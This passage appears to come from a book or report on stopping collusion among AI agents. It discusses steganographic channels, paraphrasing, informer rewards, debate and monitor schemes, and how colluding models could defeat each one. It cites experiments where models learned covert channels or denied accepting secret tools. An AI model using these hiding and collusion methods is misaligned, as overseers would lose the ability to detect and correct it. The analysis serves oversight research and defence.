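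The best threshold then depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% at a 0.1% rate. That probe relied largely on the colluders' instructions, so these rates are probably too optimistic for agents that decide to collude by themselves, but they show what is at stake. If 10 out of 1,000 groups collude, the expected results are:

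| False-alarm rate | Honest groups accused | Colluding groups missed | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 1.4 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

The higher false-alarm rate leads to 8.9 more false accusations but 1.6 fewer misses. It is the better choice if a miss is more than about 5.6 times as harmful as a false accusation, even though most of the accusations would be wrong. A mild response, such as a second review, makes false accusations less harmful and so justifies accepting more of them.

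More generally, suppose that acting against a colluding group prevents the harm. If P is the probability that a group is colluding, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false accusation, acting is worthwhile when P × M exceeds (1 − P) × A, or

P > A/(A + M).

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false accusation, the principal should act whenever P is above 1/101, or just under 1%. In the example, 1% of groups collude, so the principal should treat every group as suspect until it has evidence to the contrary. The detector is then mainly useful for clearing groups. With a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 0.14% of the groups that trigger no alarm are colluding, so the principal can leave them alone. But if the detector can't pick up any trace of collusion, the lack of an alarm is no evidence that a group is innocent, and the principal has to check every group or use rules that work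 even when all its agents collude.

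## Narrowing the channel and splitting the coalition

Even when a detector finds nothing, a principal can make secret collusion harder. The principal can give agents less freedom in how they write, which leaves fewer places to hide a message, and can make it harder for members of a coalition to understand and trust one another.

### Protocols with only one valid message

Cryptographers ran into the problem of hidden messages in card games played without a dealer. Players in different places can have their computers shuffle and deal jointly by exchanging encrypted messages. But the encryption depends on random numbers, which give cheats a new channel. A player who chooses those numbers freely can use them to tell an accomplice their cards without anyone else noticing.

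*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) describes a way to prevent hidden messages that nobody can detect. In poker, the protocol makes all the random choices before the cards are dealt. Players can still hide messages at that stage, but they have no cards yet, so they can't share anything they couldn't have discussed before the game. After the deal, each player's software uses only those earlier random choices, so once a player has decided to raise or fold, only one message is valid. The honest players stop the game if they receive any other.

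The honest players have to check each message without seeing the secret numbers behind it, so they rely on a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true but reveals nothing else. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs need fresh random numbers, which would reopen the channel, so Lepinski and colleagues use a kind in which a player's secret key determines the only acceptable proof. An accomplice who knew this key could read the player's secrets from its proofs. The key therefore depends on random numbers that the other players supply in sealed physical envelopes. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone receives one, so a player learns its numbers too late to pass them on. One honest player is enough to make the key unpredictable.

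Such a protocol exists for any finite game in which everyone sees every action, if certain standard cryptographic functions exist. Lepinski and colleagues prove that the envelopes, the finite length and the visible actions are all necessary. Poker qualifies if players announce which cards they are exchanging, but not if they announce only how many.

The protocol does not prevent players from signaling through the game's own actions. Two poker players can agree beforehand on what a raise will mean, or signal through the timing of their moves. The protocol would have delivered US West's bids in the FCC's auction, including the market numbers in them, because the bids were valid actions. Only changing the actions themselves, as click-box bidding does, removes such signals.

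### Doing without envelopes

Agents that meet online cannot exchange envelopes. *Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, by Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, replaces them with a preparation step in which each party publishes a single message. An observer who only reads the subsequent exchange can then check it for hidden communication. If the observer raises no alarm, the receiver can guess even one hidden bit only negligibly better than by tossing a coin.

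At least one party must be honest during the preparation, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that this condition is essentially unavoidable. Their example is a server that classifies data for clients and proves that each answer is correct. If a virus infects the server after the preparation, it cannot leak the server's secrets through the proofs. With AI agents, a principal would likewise have to complete the preparation before the agents began to collude.

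*Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection* (Quach, Tyner and Wichs, 2025) bases proofs of this kind on a different cryptographic assumption and repairs a circular argument in earlier work. It also uses the proofs to build a general method for detecting hidden leaks by passive monitoring.

In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues add randomness instead of removing it. All messages pass through a go-between, which scrambles them so that the recipient sees none of the sender's random choices. They compare this to an auction by an Israeli health fund, which put bidders in separate rooms, searched them for phones and sent an auctioneer from room to room. If the go-between is honest, at most one extra bit gets through, revealing whether anybody quit. In an earlier version, a party could also signal by choosing when to quit, which conveys about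 10 bits in a protocol of 1,024 rounds. If the go-between is dishonest, colluders can talk through it freely, but the honest parties' secrets keep their usual protection.

All these protocols separate the player that chooses an action from the software that turns it into a message. A language model that writes its own reports does both jobs, and a report has no single correct wording that others could check it against. A principal can get some of the benefit of separation by letting the agent choose from a short menu and having ordinary software write the message. A choice among eight options carries at most 3 bits, but the agent can then report only what the menu's designer foresaw. Motwani and colleagues show that a neural network can compute effectively random numbers from its inputs if the inputs vary enough, so taking away a model's random numbers would not be sufficient.

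### Rewriting what agents write

If agents have to write freely, an overseer can *paraphrase* their messages, replacing each with a new text that has the same meaning. Motwani and colleagues describe writing as two steps, in which the agent picks a meaning and then picks words to express it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and chooses new words without regard to the old ones, so anything hidden in the wording disappears. What survives cannot exceed the entropy of the meaning, that is, the unpredictability of what the agent says rather than of how it words it. An agent that has a choice about what to say can therefore still send a signal, however thoroughly the overseer rewrites its words. Suppose an agent reports on a supplier about which it knows eight facts:

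| What the agent can choose | Entropy of meaning per report (bits) | Fewest reports that can carry ten hidden bits on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since only one fact is relevant | 0 | No number is enough |
| One of eight facts, with an obvious choice 90% of the time | 0.75 | 14 |
| One of eight equally suitable facts | 3 | 4 |
| The order of all eight facts, with every order equally natural | 15.3 | 1 |

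Motwani and colleagues expect agents to send less than this limit in practice, partly because the same words can express several meanings. The limit assumes that the agent chooses each meaning as often as usual. An agent could send more by choosing rare meanings more often, at the risk of looking unusual.

An overseer could also change the content, for example by reordering the facts, but it would need to understand the task very well. The order of an agent's steps may depend on events that the overseer cannot see, and changing that order could spoil the work. Even ordinary paraphrasing delays every message and may introduce errors.

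The experiments in *Despite Instructions* suggest that paraphrasing weakens a covert channel without closing it. Paraphrasing the messages of pairs that had already learned to communicate secretly cut the receiver's success rate from 98.8% to 45%, where guessing would give 25%. But three new pairs that had a paraphraser between them from the start still learned to communicate, with success rates between 75% and 87.5%, compared with 100% for matching pairs without one. A test that adds paraphrasing only after agents have developed a channel may therefore overstate how well paraphrasing works. *Despite Instructions* also reports that some of the paraphrased texts changed the facts.

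Paraphrasing can also expose hidden content instead of destroying it. A paraphraser can shrink the steganographic gap by making a message less useful to the receiver or more useful to the outsider. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap while preserving the receiver's performance, which favours making the hidden content readable to the outsider. The gap shrank, though only in a simulated task.

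### Why training may not remove hidden messages

A principal might prefer to train agents not to send hidden messages at all. An obvious approach is to train them to reduce the *mutual information* I(U;X) between an agent's messages U and a secret X. This is the number of bits that the messages reveal about the secret to someone who knows nothing else, so it may not measure what they reveal to a receiver who knows more.

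Suppose that two agents share the result of a secret coin toss, which determines which of two replies means "my cost is high". To an overseer, both replies are equally likely whatever the cost, so I(U;X) is zero. The receiver knows the coin toss and learns the cost exactly. If K stands for what the agents both know, and K is independent of the secret, then

I(U;X) ≤ I(U;X|K)

where the right side is what the messages reveal to someone who knows K. In the example it is 1 bit. Training that reduces only the left side can therefore succeed completely and leave the hidden channel intact.

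To close the channel, the trainer has to reduce the right side for everything the agents might both know. Motwani and colleagues argue that this is generally intractable if the agents' shared knowledge is large or unknown, because the number of possible secret keys grows exponentially with their length. Even knowing K may not help. If K contains a public key and only the receiver has the matching private key, the sender can hide messages that the overseer cannot read.

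The argument applies to training that treats the model as a black box and judges it by what its messages reveal. It means that a trainer can't confirm success by finding that the messages reveal nothing. It doesn't show that training usually produces agents with secret keys, or that training cannot make a model less inclined to collude.

Motwani and colleagues also suggest limiting what agents can do. A principal could withhold tools such as the one GPT-4 needed for encryption, though this would make the agent less useful. Developers could also remove material about steganography from the training data, but finding all of it is hard, and agents may learn to hide messages while they work.

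### Keeping agents apart

Agents that learn to communicate through experience need to remember that experience. In *Despite Instructions*, receivers did little better than guessing when the researchers removed their history with the sender, even though the messages were the same. Shortening the history was not enough. A receiver that kept only the last eight of 60 rounds was still right about 96% of the time. An overseer would have to clear memories very often, which would also stop agents from learning to work together. Clearing memories also does not remove schemes that agents bring from their training, like those GPT-4 and its copy agreed on without communicating.

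Principals can also keep changing who works with whom. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest shuffling agents between groups and giving them pseudonyms that change over time. This makes cheating on an agreement harder to punish. In the notation used earlier for repeated play, if an agent with discount factor δ meets the same partner in any later round with probability m, and only that partner punishes it, the agreement holds when

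D − C ≤ m × (C − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

With the earlier profits (C = 50 for colluding, D = 90 for cheating and P = 20 under punishment), and agents paired at random in every round, larger pools demand more patience:

| Agents in the pool | Chance of meeting the same partner next round | Smallest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 |

The protection is weaker if agents can warn one another about one that has cheated. It also does nothing against collusion that needs no punishment, such as always reporting a high cost to a principal that pays for matching reports.

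Random assignment also makes it unlikely that members of a small coalition will work together. If 5 agents out of 50 belong to the coalition, two agents chosen at random will both be members less than 1% of the time. But if all 50 are copies of a model that tends to collude, any pair may collude.

Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend mixing models with different designs and training, citing Keppo and colleagues' finding that such differences reduce collusion. But Lee found that mixed markets of language models were overall no less collusive than markets of copies of the same model, which counts against relying on this approach. Mixing models may do more to disrupt hidden messages. In *Despite Instructions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol learned to read secrets from the messages of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet did not learn to read Sol's. Mixing therefore blocked the channel in only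 one direction, and a principal could not have known which without testing the pair.

### Paying a member to inform

Colluding agents can read the messages they hide from outsiders, so any of them can report the others. Suppose five agents share a gain of 100 from colluding, and the principal offers 25 to the first one that reports the others. An informer gives up its share of the gain, so each agent will stay silent only if its share is at least 25. Keeping all five silent would require 125, but the coalition has only 100. However it divides that gain, at least one agent receives 20 or less and does better by informing.

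In general, a coalition of n agents with a total gain of G can resist a reward of R only if

G ≥ n × R.

Any reward above G/n breaks a coalition of n agents. If G is 100, this threshold is 50 for two agents, 20 for five and 10 for ten, so a smaller reward is enough to break a larger coalition. The threshold falls because the principal has to reward only one informer, while the coalition has to satisfy every member who might inform.

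The calculation assumes that agents cannot bind each other to silence. If each of the five had left a deposit of 10 with the coalition and would lose it by informing, the reward would have to exceed 30. Repeated collusion also raises the reward needed. If the five gain 100 in every round and have a discount factor δ of 0.9, each agent's share of 20 per round is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, so a single payment of 25 would not persuade any of them to inform.

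### Leniency without a reward

Competition authorities often offer informers *leniency*, a reduced penalty or none at all, instead of payment. This works through fear that someone else will confess first. Suppose that each of the five agents pays a fine of 50 if another reports it, but nothing if it is the first to report. An agent that thinks another will report with probability q expects

20 × (1 − q) − 50 × q

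from staying silent, and zero from reporting first. Reporting is better if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. But if all five trust each other, q is zero and silence pays, so leniency can fail where a reward of 25 would succeed.

Antitrust cases show that leniency can lead firms to report cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe how MAN revealed a European cartel of truck manufacturers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion, with reductions for several that cooperated. US policy also guarantees the first firm to confess amnesty from criminal prosecution. Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that paying informers a share of the fines, as some US financial regulators do, can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips.

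The amount of collusion that leniency prevents is harder to measure, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden or never form. The truck cartel had run for a long time before MAN's confession ended it. Firms also have stronger reasons to confess than most AI agents do, because they have assets to lose and their managers may go to prison.

Tacit collusion may leave agents with nothing to confess, but a principal can still reward the first one to stop colluding. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) for pricing algorithms, in which the authority compensates the first seller to cut its price if the others punish it. With the profits used above, a payment of 30 per round would raise a punished seller's profit from 20 to 50. Cheating would then bring 90 now and 50 in every later round, which is better than colluding for 50 every round, however patient the seller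 is. In theory the authority never has to pay, because every seller rushes to cut its price first, but in practice it would have to distinguish price cuts meant as punishment from ordinary competition.

### Making informer rewards work for AI agents

A reward for informing works only if it influences the agent. A principal can add the reward to the score an agent learns from in training, but promising points to an already trained model may have little effect. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, eight models accepted secret tools just as often after the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points and survival. Threats are also weak, because an agent can escape its record if someone copies, resets or slightly modifies it.

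The principal can plant informers instead of relying on ordinary agents' motives. Idowu and colleagues propose agents whose own objective includes exposing collusion. If such agents make up 10% of a large pool and look like the rest, an agent that recruits four partners at random has a 34% chance of choosing at least one informer.

The overseer must also be able to verify reports, or agents will accuse innocent rivals. Suppose it confirms 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones, and an informer loses a deposit of 10 if its report fails. With a reward of 25, a false report brings

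0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 10 = −6.5

on average, so it doesn't pay. But a true report now brings only 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 18, less than the 20 from staying silent. If an informer loses its share of the gain whether or not the overseer believes it, the reward has to exceed 27.5.

Human informers can hand over emails and documents, but AI agents may offer only summaries or internal data that are hard to check. An agent that has used a secret key could reveal it, and the overseer could then decode the messages. The overseer should test the key on messages the informer has not yet seen, because an informer that has already seen an innocent message can invent a long enough key to make it appear to contain any plan. Agents that learned to collude through training may have no key to reveal, and may not represent what they are doing as collusion.

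Finally, agents must not be able to profit by staging collusion. If the principal pays an informer 25 and fines nobody, five agents can pretend to conspire, have one of them report it, and share the money. They can also take turns as the informer. Fining the other four at least 6.25 each would cancel the group's profit.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026), which deals with groups of robots and other physical agents, applies this principle by funding the reward from deposits that the reported agents forfeit. The informer appears to be penalized like the others but gets its money back through the reward, which helps protect it from retaliation. An agent can still lure others into a scheme in order to report them, since its victims pay the fines.

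Idowu and colleagues did not test their proposals, and no published experiment appears to have paid language models to expose their partners. The closest evidence is discouraging, since some of the newer models in Zeng and Rudzicz's study publicly denied having accepted a secret tool. Defences can also interfere with each other. An agent limited to a few fixed messages cannot report a conspiracy unless one of those messages allows it to.

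## Oversight that sets AI systems against each other

An informer reports collusion it has joined, but a principal can also make it an agent's regular job to find fault with other agents. Several proposals for overseeing AI systems take this approach because people may be unable to judge the systems' work unaided. Whether this kind of oversight resists collusion depends on how much the agents can gain by colluding and how much each could gain by defecting.

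### Debate as a zero-sum game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a game. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Each agent is rewarded only for winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Because each debater picks the strongest reply, the debate narrows to one point, and the judge doesn't have to weigh every argument about both places. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In an idealised version with perfect debaters,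 a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in Go when the number of turns is limited. Without a debate, the same judge could only check answers that come with a short proof.

If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, the debaters' payoffs always add up to 1. This makes the game *zero-sum* in the sense that one debater can gain only what the other loses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has the same structure, where one debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts a claim and the other's is one minus that probability.

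Let v_A and v_B be what the debaters expect from honest play, and u_A and u_B what they expect from some joint plan. A side contract can also include payments y_A and y_B, which add up to zero. Both debaters are better off only if

u_A + y_A > v_A and u_B + y_B > v_B.

Adding the two conditions gives u_A + u_B > v_A + v_B. But both sides equal 1, so no side contract can benefit both debaters. The proof makes no assumption about how they communicate, so it holds even if they have a perfect hidden channel. Acting on signals from a shared source does not help them either. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) notes that in zero-sum games, every equilibrium based on such signals is also an ordinary equilibrium in which players act separately.

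Irving and colleagues argue that repeating the game changes nothing, because each debate is zero-sum on its own. This argument has a small gap if the debaters are not equally patient. Suppose Bob values a win in the next debate half as much as one now, while Alice values it 90% as much. If Alice loses the first debate on purpose and Bob does the same in the next two, Bob gains 0.125 compared with honest play and Alice gains 0.355. But once Bob has won, he does better to argue honestly, so the deal works only if something forces him to keep it.

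### A stake in the judge's mistake

The debaters' total reward is the same whether they tell the truth or lie. The rules therefore give a coalition no reason to prefer either, and even a small interest outside the game can determine which it chooses.

Suppose that each debater gains 0.2 whenever the judge accepts a false answer, and that if both give the same answer, the judge believes it and picks a winner at random:

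| | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both argue for the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both argue for the same false answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Alice argues for the false answer and Bob exposes it | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

By colluding, the pair gains 0.4 to share. What protects the judge now is that Bob can earn another 0.3 by betraying Alice. If they meet repeatedly and a betrayal ends their cooperation, the earlier condition for keeping an agreement applies. With a prize of w for winning and an outside stake of s for each debater, they keep the agreement when

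δ ≥ 1 − 2s/w.

With a prize of 1 and a stake of 0.2, the debaters need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to sustain collusion. Doubling the prize raises this minimum to 0.8. If the stake reaches half the prize, neither debater gains by betraying the other, even in a single debate.

Outside stakes could arise in several ways. Irving and colleagues warn that a capable debater might hack the system that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. They also considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but concluded that the debaters could then tell consistent lies. Training the debaters as copies of one model keeps them evenly matched, but it also makes them likely to gain from the same mistakes. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover but would also help colluding debaters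 check that a partner intended to keep its word.

Agents with an outside stake can mislead the judge without making any deal. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies agents that know which of two possible answers to a question is true and slightly prefer the human to choose the false one. They answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and then present evidence. The human can choose only among the answers they gave, and one randomly picked agent that gave the chosen answer earns a reward of 1. Evidence for the true answer is slightly more convincing, but not enough to outweigh an extra agent on the other side.

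The agents all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if the number is odd. With two agents, if the first lies, the second can tell the truth and win alone, because the truth wins ties. With three agents there are no ties. If the first two disagree, the third has the same chance of the reward whichever side it joins, so it lies because it slightly prefers a wrong answer. The other two foresee this and lie too. The pattern reverses if the agents want the human to be right but the truth is harder to support. A principal that doesn't know what its agents want therefore can't tell how many to use.

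The good result for two agents no longer holds if they can make a side contract. If a correct human answer lowers each agent's expected payoff by 0.2, two honest agents expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 each, while two that agree on a lie expect 0.5 each. Their joint gain from lying is again 0.4, and because they agree, no debate takes place.

### Prover-estimator debate

Even without collusion, a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw that nobody can find. For example, it can claim that a large number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and saying that no range contains a factor. Its opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, but may be unable to say which range contains a factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw.

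1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward if she has spotted an error in the direction she named, and loses if the error runs the other way.
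4. They break that claim down in the same way, until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice also earns an initial reward if Bob's first estimate supports her answer, and Bob loses whatever she earns. If Alice hides a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, Bob can express doubt about all her claims, and she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Alice answers nearly every question correctly in equilibrium. She must be able to break the question into claims she can answer, and small errors in those claims must have little effect on the conclusion. A number ρ measures how large this effect can be. Bob must also respond to Alice's strategy about as well as he can, which doesn't take vastly more computing power than she has.

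A colluding Bob violates the last condition. Suppose Alice gives a false answer, Bob rates it as certain, and Alice accepts all his later estimates. By the rules of the game, she earns 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times they break a claim down. An honest Alice facing an honest Bob earns the same amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, but this works only if Bob is trying to win.

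Bob also gives up very little by colluding. In an example from the paper, the main claim is that most studies support a drug. Two-thirds of them do, and ρ is 4. With three levels of claims, exposing Alice's false answer would save Bob only 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, although the reward in the last round can be as high as 1. If Alice then betrayed him by pointing out that his later, honest estimates contradict his first one, he would lose about another 0.016. An outside stake of 0.2 is larger than both losses combined, so Bob would collude without any enforcement. If Alice keeps the deal, the principal would have to multiply all the rewards by more than 50 to outweigh that stake.

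The theorems assume a zero-sum game with no outside stakes, so none of this contradicts them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether debaters could hide information in the claims they choose. Alice may have many acceptable ways to break down a question, and her choice among them could carry a hidden message.

### What a safety case for debate has to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. Its example is a system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research. The paper concludes that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind.

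Several of the gaps that Buhl and colleagues identify concern collusion. The debaters might never try certain good counterarguments during training because they don't want humans to learn of them. Training can reward only what the debaters try, so it would never reinforce these arguments. If both debaters hold back the same arguments, the effect is the same as a side contract, even though they have exchanged no messages. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards in this way, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it.

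The judge is another weak point. Human judges are expensive, so a model trained to imitate human judgement would decide most debates. Buhl and colleagues consider the possibility that this model deliberately misrepresents what humans think, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. The zero-sum argument does not rule this out, because it covers only the two debaters.

The safety case also tolerates a small share of bad actions, because it assumes that sabotage requires several of them together. Suppose that 1% of a system's actions are bad, that the company resets it after every 100 actions, and that sabotage takes five bad ones. If bad actions occur independently, the system takes at least five between resets only about 0.3% of the time. But if copies from ten of these periods could combine their bad actions, they would have at least five about 97% of the time. Buhl and colleagues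 note that resetting the system may not prevent this, since copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

Experiments have mostly tested whether debate helps the judge. In Irving and colleagues' test, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge, a small image-recognition program. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. The experiment could not have revealed collusion, because Irving and colleagues had assigned one debater to tell the truth and the other to lie.

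In later experiments with people and language models, Buhl and colleagues find some evidence that debate improves accuracy when the debaters have information the judge lacks. By 2025 this benefit had not carried over to tasks where the debaters had little or no such advantage. A principal needs debate to help on those tasks if it hopes to oversee systems that reason better than it does, rather than systems that only have more information.

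### Paying one system to watch another

A principal can also pay one agent to watch another. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this arrangement in 1986 with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor can conceal the proof but not forge it, and the agent can offer a bribe to keep it concealed.

Suppose that hiding a fault is worth 10 to the agent. Bribes usually lose some of their value because they have to stay secret or take the form of favours, so let each unit the agent pays be worth only 0.6 to the supervisor. The agent will pay at most 10, which is worth 6 to the supervisor, so the principal must pay at least 6 for a truthful report. In general, if hiding the fault is worth G and a unit of bribe is worth k, the reward R must satisfy

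R ≥ k × G.

A harsher penalty makes supervision more expensive. If the principal adds a fine of 10 for every reported fault, hiding a fault is worth 20 to the agent and the reward has to rise to 12. The principal can save money by making bribes harder to pay. If k falls to 0.2, a reward of 2 is enough to prevent the original bribe of 10. With AI systems, this means limiting what a monitored model can do for its monitor, for example by making sure the two never swap roles.

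If the supervisor can invent faults, it can threaten an innocent agent with a false report, which is *extortion* rather than bribery. A report costs the agent 10 whether or not it is true, so an innocent agent will pay as much as a guilty one. The agent then has no reason to avoid faults. The reward meant for truthful reports makes this worse, because the supervisor can earn 6 by carrying out its threat.

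The principal can weaken the threat by checking reports. If it exposes half of all false reports and fines the supervisor 10 for each, a false report brings

0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2.

A supervisor that thinks only about this case won't carry out such a threat, so the agent can ignore it. But a supervisor that deals with many agents may carry it out to protect its reputation.

*Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2022) studies agents and supervisors that can commit to threats. The agent knows its own cost, and the supervisor has a rough indication of it, which the agent also sees. In ordinary collusion, either side can refuse a side contract and act alone, so the principal is affected by which of them is the stronger bargainer only when extortion is possible. If the agent is stronger, it can take everything the supervisor might gain, because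 the supervisor knows nothing that the agent doesn't. The supervisor then approves whatever the agent wants to report, and the principal gains nothing by hiring the supervisor. If the supervisor is stronger, hiring it can be worthwhile.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari use this result to explain two reforms. An experiment in India in 2009–10 randomly assigned pollution auditors to a group of firms that had previously chosen their own. The auditors reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. In 2011, Italy began assigning auditors to town budgets at random instead of letting mayors appoint them. Towns collected more property tax and paid off more debt, especially where the risk of corruption was high. Random assignment may also have worked in other ways, such as by giving work to strict auditors whom firms would have avoided. Either way, the results suggest that an AI system, or the team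 that wants to release it, should not choose its own monitor.

### When the monitor needs no bribe

Tirole's supervisor has no interest in the fault itself. If the monitor is instead a copy of the agent with the same aim, it also values a hidden fault at 10. The principal then has to offer a reward of 10 to make up for what the monitor would lose by reporting, or 16 if the agent can also bribe it. These amounts rise to 100 and 160 if the monitor values each unit of reward at only 0.1, and no amount is enough if it doesn't value the reward at all.

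Such a monitor also leaves much less to detect, because it doesn't have to negotiate, send a message or receive a payment. Each copy only has to overlook the same faults, so principals lose the protection that obstacles to side contracts give them in economic models.

A copy might also miss a fault because it makes the same mistakes as the agent. A larger reward doesn't help with this either, but the principal can test for it by planting known faults. A monitor that misses them even when nothing is at stake probably can't detect them. If it reports faults in practice tasks but not similar ones in real work, it may be choosing to hide them. Research on control protocols tests ways to monitor a system that may be working against its overseers.

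### Paying for agreement

When a principal can't tell a correct report from a false one, it can pay agents according to how their reports compare. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced this method in 2005 as *peer prediction*. Like Cremer and McLean's cross-check, it uses each report as evidence about the others.

Suppose two AI reviewers examine programs, of which 20% have a flaw, and each reviewer judges a program correctly 90% of the time. The simplest scheme pays 1 whenever they agree. If both report honestly and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

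0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If both call every program "fine" without reading it, they agree and earn 1 every time. Like the two suppliers who always reported a high cost, they can do this without exchanging a message.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013. The principal still pays reviewers for agreeing on the same program, but subtracts the rate at which their reports on different programs agree. Reviewers who always say "fine" agree just as often on different programs, so they score zero. Honest reviewers report a flaw 26% of the time, so their reports on different programs agree with probability 0.26² + 0.74² ≈ 0.62, which leaves them a score of about 0.20.

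This defeats the empty answer but not a better-planned one. The reviewers could report a flaw whenever a program has an odd number of lines. If half of all programs do, they always agree about the same program and agree half the time about different ones:

| | Agreement on the same program | Agreement on different programs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Always "fine" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
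| "Flaw" if the number of lines is odd | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Colluding reviewers now earn more than twice as much as honest ones, and their reports are useless. No formula based only on the reports can completely rule this out. Two reviewers who report an irrelevant feature that both can see produce the same pattern of reports as two perfect reviewers would if half of all programs were flawed. The principal could tell these cases apart if it knew how common flaws are, but the reviewers could then choose a feature that is as common as flaws.

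To break the tie, the principal needs to verify some reports independently. Suppose it checks a few programs itself and, for those, replaces the agreement score with a reward of 10 for a correct report. Honest reports are right 90% of the time, while reports based on the number of lines are right half the time. Honest reports then earn more if the principal checks at least 7% of programs. If it dropped the agreement score and rewarded only correct reports on the programs it checked, honest reports would earn more at any rate of checking, ignoring the effort involved. Rewarding agreement therefore increases the amount of checking needed to deter this kind of collusion.

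Language models pose a problem for peer prediction even when they don't collude. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the rate that Kim and colleagues found. A scheme that rewards agreement would then reward a shared mistake on 12% of questions. Subtracting the models' agreement on other questions doesn't remove this reward, because the mistakes depend on the question. Training on such a score could reinforce the models' shared errors, and the principal would see only that they agreed more often.

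### Why the principal cannot sell its stake

Economic theory has a stronger defence than any of these schemes. In the mechanisms of Che and Kim, the principal receives a fixed payoff and the agents bear all the consequences of their reports, so collusion can't hurt the principal. Debate holds only the debaters' total reward constant, so a principal that believes their lie still suffers the loss.

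A company would sell its stake in a program's safety to the reviewers by paying them a fixed fee and making them cover any damage. If a failure cost 1,000, reviewers who had approved the program would lose 1,000, so they would want to find the flaws even if they colluded. This arrangement could work for a firm that sells tested software and can afford to cover the damage, but it has several problems when the reviewers are AI systems.

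The principal has to be able to find out when the agents have failed. Che and Kim's buyer knows whether it has received the good, but someone who asks an AI system a hard question may never learn whether the answer was true. The principal would need to recognise false answers to penalise the agents for them, and it consulted the agents because it couldn't judge the answers itself.

The loss also has to be one that money can compensate for. Money can compensate a company for a day's lost sales, but not people who die because of a false safety report. The larger the possible harm, the less likely it is that anyone could pay for it.

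Training rewards also differ from money in that a developer who subtracts 1,000 points from a model's score receives nothing, unlike a buyer who is paid 1,000 by a supplier. The penalty may change the model's behaviour, but the developer still bears any damage in full. A principal can therefore use training rewards to reproduce the agents' incentives under the sale, but not the fixed payoff that protected the principal.

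Finally, Che and Kim's method generally fails when there are only two agents and they are correlated, and two copies of a model that read the same program are about as correlated as agents can be. In theory, adding a third agent usually helps, but only if the agents value money and are risk-neutral.

### Whether capable systems would act as one

Researchers disagree about whether a principal could keep very capable AI systems from colluding. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent systems that answer questions. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he argued that collusion becomes fragile when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and roles, because a conspiracy to deceive the principal has to include every system that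 could expose it. He also argued that a principal can keep the systems from communicating or building up a shared history, and can reward them for finding one another's errors.

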